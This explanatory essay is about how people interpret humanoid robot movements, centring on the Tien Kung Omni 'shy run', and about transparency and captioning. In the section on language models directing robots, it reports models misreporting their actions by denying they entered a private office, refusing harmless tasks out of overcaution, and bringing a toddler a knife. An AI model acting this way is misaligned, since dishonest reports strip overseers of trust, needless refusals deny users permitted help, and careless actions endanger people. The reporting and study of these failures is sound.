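| Usually raises the arm on the ball's side | 90% | 0.53 bits |
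| Always raises its left arm | 50% | 0 |
| Always raises the arm on the wrong side | 0% | 1 bit |

The robot that always raises its left arm is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero on this measure because assuming that it wants to block the ball doesn't help predict its movements. Omni's policy will also score zero if it receives no information about objects. In the last row, a robot that consistently avoids an outcome counts as just as goal-directed as one that pursues it, because the comparison policies include those with the lowest attainable score. Researchers have to check separately whether the robot is pursuing the outcome or avoiding it.

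The result also depends on the choice of U. If U is 1 whenever the hands are near the face, Omni scores highly because it always holds its hands there. Joint angles vary continuously, so anyone testing a running robot would also have to decide how to divide them into distinct actions.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that researchers looking for goals inside a network have trouble settling what counts as one. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with several interacting agents.

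That may be right about a single, absolute score. It is a weaker objection to the tests above, because most of them compare one condition with another. Researchers can determine whether Omni's hands move when a ball approaches, even if they disagree about whether moving them would amount to a goal.

### Football robots that follow the ball

Some learned movements pass these tests. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained humanoid robots about half a metre tall to play one-against-one football. The robots learned in simulation, partly by playing against earlier versions of themselves, and then played on a real pitch. They learned to anticipate the ball's path and block their opponent's shots.

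A motion-capture system gave the policy the positions of the ball and the opponent, so it had the information it needed to defend, and its movements depended on that information. If the ball comes from another direction, a defender of this kind goes somewhere else, and we can predict where by assuming it is trying to block the shot. This counts as a goal by Dennett's standard, though a narrow one. Whether it counts by Fodor's standard is still open, because a policy can respond to the ball in the right way without representing a blocked shot.

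Even here, the conclusion applies to only part of the movement. A robot's position depends on the ball, but the way it bends its knees to get there partly reflects the strength of its gears. The learned gait strained the robots' knees enough to damage the gears, so the researchers added a penalty for high knee torque.

A robot can also pursue a goal briefly and then stop pursuing it. The household robot in *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* backed away after a failed grasp, turned and tried again, although none of the demonstrations it had learned from included a retry. Reaching the same end in a new way is a good sign that a movement is directed at something. But the robot would also carry a box to the garage and leave without putting it down, so its movements were directed at grasping the object but not at completing the errand.

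### When a language model gives the orders

More robots now use a language model to choose what to do and a fast controller to move the body. The two parts can represent completely different things, so evidence of a goal in one isn't evidence of that goal in the other.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated that a language model would need to issue about 83 commands a second to control a legged robot's joints in real time. Without extended reasoning, they measured current models at 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A controller running at 50 steps a second takes 125 to 250 steps in that time. No report suggests that a language model was directing Omni, but at that speed one could have issued only 9 to 18 commands during the whole race and would have been too slow to time a single arm swing.

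The tests of direct control support this. Even when the researchers paused the simulator while the models generated their responses, no model got a collapsed Unitree G1 to stand up. The models did much better when they supervised a previously trained controller. In one set of tasks, a model received camera images from a four-legged robot and sent back only three numbers, for forward, sideways and turning speed, while a trained policy moved the legs. If a humanoid were connected in this way, the model could direct it to approach a person but could not command it to cover its face.

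A robot's path can also differ from the one the model commanded. In one of Berman and colleagues' tasks, the robot patrolled four points while the researchers secretly added a growing error to the model's commands. A viewer would see the robot wander off its route, even though each command would have been reasonable if the robot had carried it out correctly.

A robot can look indecisive because of how often it replans. The student's household robot at first revised its plan at every step, and sometimes tried to open a door it was already walking through. When the team made it carry out 50 actions, about two seconds' worth, before planning again, its success at navigation tasks rose from roughly 30 to 100 per cent. The robot would have looked far more determined, although its instructions had not changed.

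Researchers have to test the language model while it is controlling a robot to judge the upper layer. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) did this in December 2026 with the five latest generally available Claude models, in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They tested each model in six everyday situations, once as a written hypothetical and once with the model controlling a simulated robot.

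The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but did much worse when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

The researchers say they designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figures don't show how often such failures would happen in real homes or offices. More simulations would give a more exact rate for the same toddler and knife, but still not a rate for real settings. The researchers conclude only that written tests can greatly overestimate how safely a model will behave when it controls a robot.

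The two results suggest different things about intent. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to models that misunderstood their surroundings. A model that mistakes a knife for something harmless, or doesn't realise that a toddler is asking, is trying to fetch an object, not to endanger a child. The denial is harder to explain as misperception, because the model's statement conflicted with what it knew or suspected. It also shows that when people ask a robot's language model what the robot was trying to do, the answer may be false.

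*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark from the previous month, also found that text tests failed to predict behaviour in robot tasks, with large gaps for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. But it points to a different cause, because the models it tested mostly detected the hazard. A model that detects a hazard and goes ahead is closer to choosing the harmful outcome than one that never detected it. The tasks and models differed, so both findings may be correct.

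Observers can also misread caution. Some models in *SayDo*, mainly GPT models and to a lesser degree Claude Fable 5.2, were also cautious in scenes with a safe alternative or no hazard. *SayDo* interprets this as a fixed priority on caution in certain kinds of scene, with less reasoning about the particular scene than one might assume. Moving the supposed threat is a useful test here too. If a model refuses to pour a liquid whether it is bleach or water, its refusal isn't evidence that it was protecting anyone from the bleach.

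A single episode, even one caught on film, can give the wrong idea of what such a system usually does. *SayDo* repeated its robot tasks with a second test program. The totals were close, at 28 and 27 unsafe episodes in a text version of the task and 35 and 38 in a simulator. But 52 individual episodes were unsafe under one program and safe under the other.

For a robot with both layers, the most useful record is a log of the commands passed between them. If the robot hits someone and the log contains an order to approach that person, investigators should examine the language model and what it had perceived. If the log contains only an order to stand still, they should examine the controller.

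## Explaining robot behaviour to the public

Investigators can work from a command log, but most people who see a robot clip get only a caption or an engineer's remark. In an interview with Global Times, Han Gang explained Omni's gait both by the robot's comfort and by the load on its shoulders. Someone who heard only about comfort would expect different things from the robot than someone who heard only about the load.

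### Four ways to explain a movement

A mental explanation describes a robot as if it had feelings, beliefs or aims. A mechanical one cites forces, heat or balance, and a procedural one names the program people ran and the conditions they ran it in. Some reports describe a movement without explaining it.

| Kind | Example | What a listener can predict | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental | Omni finds the posture more comfortable | The robot will keep the posture on its next run | It suggests that the robot can feel discomfort |
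| Mechanical | Fast arm swinging heats the shoulders | Cooler motors would make the posture less useful | It sounds established even if nobody has measured the heat |
| Procedural | REK's team ran a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground | The thrashing could recur if someone does this again | It can pass for a full explanation, although it leaves out how the conditions caused the thrashing |
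| None | A robot "thrashed its arms side to side", as AFP put it | Very little | Readers may supply a motive themselves |

Wording that gives a robot thoughts or feelings spreads easily because it is short. Two days after the race, *El robot «cubriéndose la cara» en los II Juegos Mundiales de Robots* (2026) reported Han's remark as "Siente que es más cómodo" ("It feels that it is more comfortable"), without the "perhaps" that appeared in one of the Chinese reports. The article included Han's explanation about the shoulders, but a reader who repeats one sentence from it will probably choose the one about comfort.

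Giving no explanation avoids giving a false one, but people may then come up with their own. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of why people reject free gifts from robots, attributes the refusals to inferred bad intentions. It uses the term "phantom costs" for hidden drawbacks, which people may imagine if they think they have too little information. A gift is very different from a kick, but something similar may have happened with the tethered H1, when the manufacturer gave no explanation and a YouTube channel offered a guess instead.

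### When mental words help

Mental words such as "thinks" work well when a robot's movement depends on what its software has detected. If a football robot misidentifies a man's foot as the ball, "it thinks your foot is the ball" is a good warning. The man can predict that the robot will follow his foot, so he knows to move his foot away. Explaining how the software estimates the ball's position wouldn't help him react any faster.

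When a fallen humanoid is running a standing-up policy, telling someone nearby that "it's trying to get up" is similarly useful, because they then know to expect the legs to keep moving until the robot is upright. Calling Omni "shy" doesn't help people predict what it will do.

People also seem to expect robots to explain their actions in terms of mental states. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots, which scored about 10, 46 and 97 out of 100 for human likeness in a public database. Each person read about ten actions, such as a household chore, and wrote how they would expect the robot to explain each one.

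Most of the 1,800 answers referred to mental capacities, even for the least humanlike robot, and such answers became more common as the robots looked more human. The capacities mentioned were mostly perception, desire or thinking. Feelings and choices rarely came up, so "it noticed the tank was low" is closer to what people expected than "it feels more comfortable".

Kopecka and Such used a broad definition of a mental explanation. They counted "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire, although someone could say the same of an automatic watering system. The robot's actions in the study were also chores with obvious purposes, which a running posture may not have. The study recorded which explanations people expected, so it can't show which ones would have best helped them predict the robot.

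The main objection to using words for mental states is that they lead people to make extra assumptions about the robot. Someone who hears that a robot is frightened may expect it to back away, or may step closer to calm it. Either could be dangerous beside a heavy machine that is about to sit down or fall over.

Describing robots in mental terms can also hide who made a mistake. Cix Liv's remark that his robot had lost its mind made the robot seem at fault, until he explained what his team had done. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) cites earlier research in which people gave robots less credit and blame, and humans more, when the robots were more transparent.

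### "It is only balance"

People who dislike explaining robot movements in mental terms sometimes overcorrect and say that a movement is only balance. "Balance" may be right, but "only" also implies that nothing else contributed and that there is nothing to worry about.

Balance is a good explanation for how some running robots move and are built. Guo Yijie, technical director of Tien Kung Ultra, explains in Global Times' *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (2026) that a running robot's waist has to rotate to balance the inertia of its legs. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, says in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that the fastest robots in the half marathon had small arms, "just big enough to provide inertial balancing".

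Neither man was talking about Omni's hands, and nobody has published a test of whether balance or shoulder load explains what the robot does with them. Balance is a more plausible explanation than shyness, but a writer who tells readers that Omni was only balancing would still be giving them an untested explanation.

Explaining that a robot moves its arms for balance also does not make the robot safe. At the Games in August, a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance and crashed hard into the buffer wall, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The loss of balance was itself the hazard. Omni, which weighs 39 kilograms, carried about 1,500 joules of kinetic energy at its average race speed, 25 times the 60 joules estimated earlier for a humanoid's kick. A spectator who walked onto the track would have been in danger whatever the arms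 were doing.

A better correction explains the cause and the risk separately. For a robot that flails as it falls, one could write: "The robot was probably trying to regain its balance. Its legs can injure anyone within reach, so stand clear until the operator has switched it off."

### One performance and general ability

Explanations can also mislead people about what else a robot can do. On 19 April 2026, a humanoid called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. It also crashed into a barricade, fell and stayed down until its handlers set it upright.

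Rodney Brooks, an emeritus MIT professor who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, told Scientific American that the robot half-marathon was a publicity stunt. He said that seeing a robot do one thing well "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human". A person who can run a half-marathon can usually also avoid a child on the course or find the way without a premade map. Brooks pointed out that these robots ran a premapped course with support crews and did not interact with real people, and he said the performance showed "no safety at all".

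Other roboticists in the article were less dismissive. Alan Fern of Oregon State University accepted that the robots without a human pilot were autonomous at that task, and compared them to early self-driving cars that could only follow a lane. He would have been more impressed by a robot that could find its way through a crowded market it had never seen. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, considered the race a turning point for worldwide interest in the field. Both views are compatible with Brooks's warning about what people infer from the race.

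People can easily make the same mistake about a posture. A person who covers their face from embarrassment knows that others are watching and cares what they think. Calling Omni shy suggests that it also knows and cares, though no one has shown that it can even detect an audience. Some spectators already distinguish physical performance from intelligence. Hou Yali, a 72-year-old at the August Games, told AFP that the event was "just a competition of speed" and no test of intelligence.

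A caption should also say how much human help the robot had, because viewers can't judge a robot's abilities from a clip without knowing this. In the half-marathon, 38 per cent of the entries ran autonomously and people piloted the rest remotely, according to the organisers.

### What happens when observers can see the robot's program

Wortham and colleagues tested whether information about a robot's program helps people understand the robot. Their robot, R5, was a small tracked vehicle that searched a pen for humans. Its plan had six priorities, which the researchers called drives. For example, "Detect Human" started when the robot sensed heat that might come from a person, and "Protect Motors" stopped the robot if its drive motors drew too much current.

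In one experiment, 45 people watched a roughly five-minute video of a robot online. For 23 of them, the video included a live diagram of the robot's plan that highlighted each drive as it became active. The other 22 saw only the robot. Afterwards everyone described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know which video each person had seen scored the answers from 0 to 6.

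The researchers then repeated the comparison at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adults watched the real robot. A screen beside the pen showed the diagram during some periods and was off during others.

| Measure | Video, no diagram | Video, diagram | Live, no diagram | Live, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
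| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The diagram nearly doubled accuracy scores in both experiments, an increase of about 0.9 standard deviations, but the average score with the diagram was still under 60 per cent of the maximum. One participant with a science or engineering background thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket, and another thought it was looking for certain colours.

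The video results also show that people's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding. Among those who did not see the diagram, 68 per cent said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but the group as a whole averaged less than 2 out of 6. The diagram greatly improved people's accuracy but hardly changed the percentage who said they understood.

Wortham and colleagues expected people to use fewer mental descriptions once they could see the robot's plan, but in the video experiment more of them said the robot was thinking. The researchers suggest that people may have been surprised by how many steps it takes to steer around a room. The increase was only just statistically significant, and a smaller increase in the live experiment was not significant. A caption can succeed even if readers still say that the robot "thinks", provided they predict its behaviour better.

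Part of the improvement may have come from viewers reading the labels. A viewer who sees "Detect Human" light up already has much of the answer to a question about the robot's task. The label is still useful, but it existed only because people had written R5's plan by hand. A learned running policy contains no list of named drives, so X-Humanoid could not show Omni's in the same way. It could instead show the reward terms, the commanded speed and the shoulder temperatures, which would explain Omni's training better than they would explain any single step.

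The display can also be spoken. In Wortham and Rogers' *The Muttering Robot*, the robot said its choice of behaviour aloud, and observers' understanding improved by a comparable amount. Specialists can need this kind of help too. Wortham and Theodorou note in *Robot transparency, trust and utility* that even a robot's designers find it increasingly hard to debug complex reasoning from behaviour alone.

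*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites research in which robots' explanations failed to improve people's understanding or decisions, and other research in which explanations at several levels of detail did better. This supports giving the public a short caption, with a fuller technical account available.

People's trust in a robot is a poor measure of how good an explanation is. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) varied how well a robot explained itself and how easily people could infer its goals from its movements. Both affected how much people trusted the robot's performance and how much they trusted it morally. A fluent but false explanation might well have affected trust too, so researchers also need to check how well people can predict what the robot will do.

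None of these experiments compared mental and mechanical captions for the same movement. Researchers could test this directly by showing Omni's run to two groups, telling one that the posture is "more comfortable" and the other that it reduces shoulder load, and then asking both how it would run in an empty stadium or with cooler motors.

### Movements that reveal a goal

Engineers can also make the movement itself easier to understand. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out from the early part of the movement.

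Suppose two cups are 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to its left and the other 10 centimetres to its right. The robot is about to pick up the right-hand cup. For an observer who knows this, the most predictable movement is a straight line. But a hand moving along that line at first seems to head almost midway between the cups, so someone who doesn't know the goal has to wait to find out. If the hand first swings out to the right, the observer can tell sooner which cup it is reaching for.

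Dragan and colleagues model the observer as someone who expects the robot to move efficiently. In a simplified version for this example, where the two cups are equally likely and equally far from the starting point, the probability that the observer assigns to the right-hand cup is

P(right) = exp(−βd_R) / (exp(−βd_R) + exp(−βd_L))

Here d_R and d_L are the distances still to go to each cup, and β is how strongly the observer expects short paths. With β at 0.5 per centimetre, the table compares three paths at the moment when the hand has moved 10 centimetres forward:

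| Path | Sideways position | P(right) | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.5 cm | 69% | 41.2 cm |
| Slightly curved | 8 cm | 92% | 42.9 cm |
| Very wide | 25 cm | 99.8% | 60.5 cm |

The slight curve makes the goal much clearer and adds only 4 per cent to the distance. The very wide path is clearer still according to the formula, which allows for only two goals. But a real observer who sees the hand go 15 centimetres past the cup may decide that the robot is reaching for neither. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found this kind of limit in studies with novice users. Exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer up to a point, beyond which the movement confused users and made them less confident that they knew the goal. They therefore restricted how far the robot could depart from the expected path.

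This method suits robots that reach for objects or cross a room with people in it. It would do little for Omni's arms, because everyone in the stadium knew the goal was the finish line. The raised hands cause the opposite problem, because they resemble a familiar gesture and so seem to reveal a goal that the robot probably doesn't have.

### Removing a misleading posture

X-Humanoid could retrain Omni with a stronger style reward, though this might make it slower. If the posture matters only to people watching at close range, the company could keep that posture for races and train a separate gait for public demonstrations.

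A more human gait might also create a new misunderstanding. Kopecka and Such found that people gave more mental explanations for robots that looked more human. They varied the robots' appearance in still pictures, so the result may not carry over to movement. If it does, a robot that runs like an athlete would no longer seem embarrassed, but people might assume it has more of an athlete's other abilities.

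Changing how a robot looks is also a poor substitute for making it safe. A robot trained to fall without dramatic flailing may still move its limbs with as much force, and bystanders may stand closer if it looks calm. Before changing a posture for appearance, engineers should check whether it warns people of a danger that the change won't remove.

### What the principles and standards ask

*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) sets out five rules, which have no legal force, for people who design, sell and use robots. Specialists from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted them in 2010 at a meeting organised by two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC).

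The fourth rule is the most relevant to misleading postures. Its plain version is that "the illusion of emotions and intent" should not be used to exploit vulnerable users. Boden and colleagues allow a robot to seem intelligent, but want anyone who owns or interacts with one to be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is.

Omni's run doesn't seem to break this rule, since the developer says nobody designed the posture, and there is no sign that anyone used it to exploit people. A company would break the rule if it noticed that people felt sorry for a shy-looking toy, trained the toy to hide its face, and told lonely customers that the toy needed a paid upgrade to feel better.

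Other rules cover the opposite error. Robots should be safe and secure like any other product, people are responsible for what robots do, and it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any particular robot. If a robot kicks someone, explaining that it was only balancing does not satisfy any of these rules.

The principles began in Britain, but China and 49 other countries endorsed five similar principles in 2019. In a 2023 update in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson, a co-author of the British principles, describes the 2019 set as essentially the same, with improvements such as a mention of sustainability.

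IEEE, an international engineering association, has written a standard that lets assessors check how transparent an autonomous system is. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, which IEEE published in March 2022 as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. The draft requires information about a system to be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and presented in a form that its audience can understand.

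These conditions are a good test for explanations of Omni. "More comfortable" is easy to understand but doesn't identify a physical cause. A list of reward weights would be relevant to the causes but mean little to most spectators. "The raised hands reduce the load on the shoulders" is clear and gives a physical cause, but anyone who gives this explanation honestly has to add that it comes from the developer and that nobody has published a test of it.

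The draft grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For the public, the first requirement is that people should be unlikely to mistake the system for anything else, and that it should identify itself when an interaction begins. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. A robot could meet the first requirement without anyone explaining its posture to the public. Investigators need much more, including a record of events before an accident. Winfield and colleagues consider something like an aircraft's flight recorder essential.

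### Correcting a viral claim

Winfield and colleagues say that the public needs balanced science journalism without hype. In the robotics principles, Boden and colleagues give engineers a more specific task, contacting journalists who publish mistaken accounts, and commit themselves to doing it. They argue that reporters don't want to look foolish and that a quiet word is usually enough. They mention a successful campaign of this kind in the late 1990s but give no figures, so it is hard to tell how well this would work on a clip that thousands of people have already shared.

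Corrections may also come too late to replace the original wording. Liv's technical explanation of his robot's thrashing was public, yet a later article still described a robot that had lost its stability sensors. Developers can reduce this problem by putting the explanation in the first post, and by stating any doubt in the same sentence as the claim so that people who shorten the text are more likely to keep it. Han's "perhaps" was easy to drop because the sentence reads well without it. It is harder to drop the doubt by accident from a sentence like "We believe it keeps the shoulders cooler, but we haven't tested that."

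### A caption for Omni

*Tien Kung Omni wins 400m race with a viral "shy run"* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, explains in about 65 words that the posture came from reinforcement learning in simulation, and it puts "shy run" in quotation marks. But it also says the robot discovered the gait "on its own", which leaves out the engineers who chose the rewards, and it omits Han's explanation of why the hands might have gone up.

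A misleading caption for the same picture could be:

> Too shy for the cameras! Bashful robot hides its face from the crowd and still wins gold.

This is memorable, and many readers would take it as a joke, but the rest would believe that the robot had noticed the crowd and wanted to avoid being seen.

Removing the mental words is not enough to make a caption informative:

> A humanoid robot runs with its hands near its face. Its movements are the result of reinforcement learning.

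Both sentences are correct, but the second would fit equally well if the robot had run with its hands at its waist. It doesn't explain this particular posture, so a reader who suspected shyness would have little reason to change their mind.

A more useful caption is:

Tien Kung Omni won the 400 metres with its hands near its face. Its developer, X-Humanoid, used simulation to train it to run and says nobody specified the posture. The team had planned a human-style arm swing. The team thinks the raised hands keep the shoulder motors cooler, but nobody has published a test of this.

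At 53 words, this is shorter than Xinhua's item. It covers what X-Humanoid trained, what the team did not specify, what the team believes and what remains untested. Readers can also work out what evidence would matter, such as shoulder temperatures with the arms in different positions. If there is only room for a headline, "Robot wins 400 metres with hands near face; developer credits cooler shoulders" keeps the attribution without suggesting that the robot is shy.

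If X-Humanoid later retrains the robot with cooler simulated motors and publishes the result, an editor would need to change only the last sentence.
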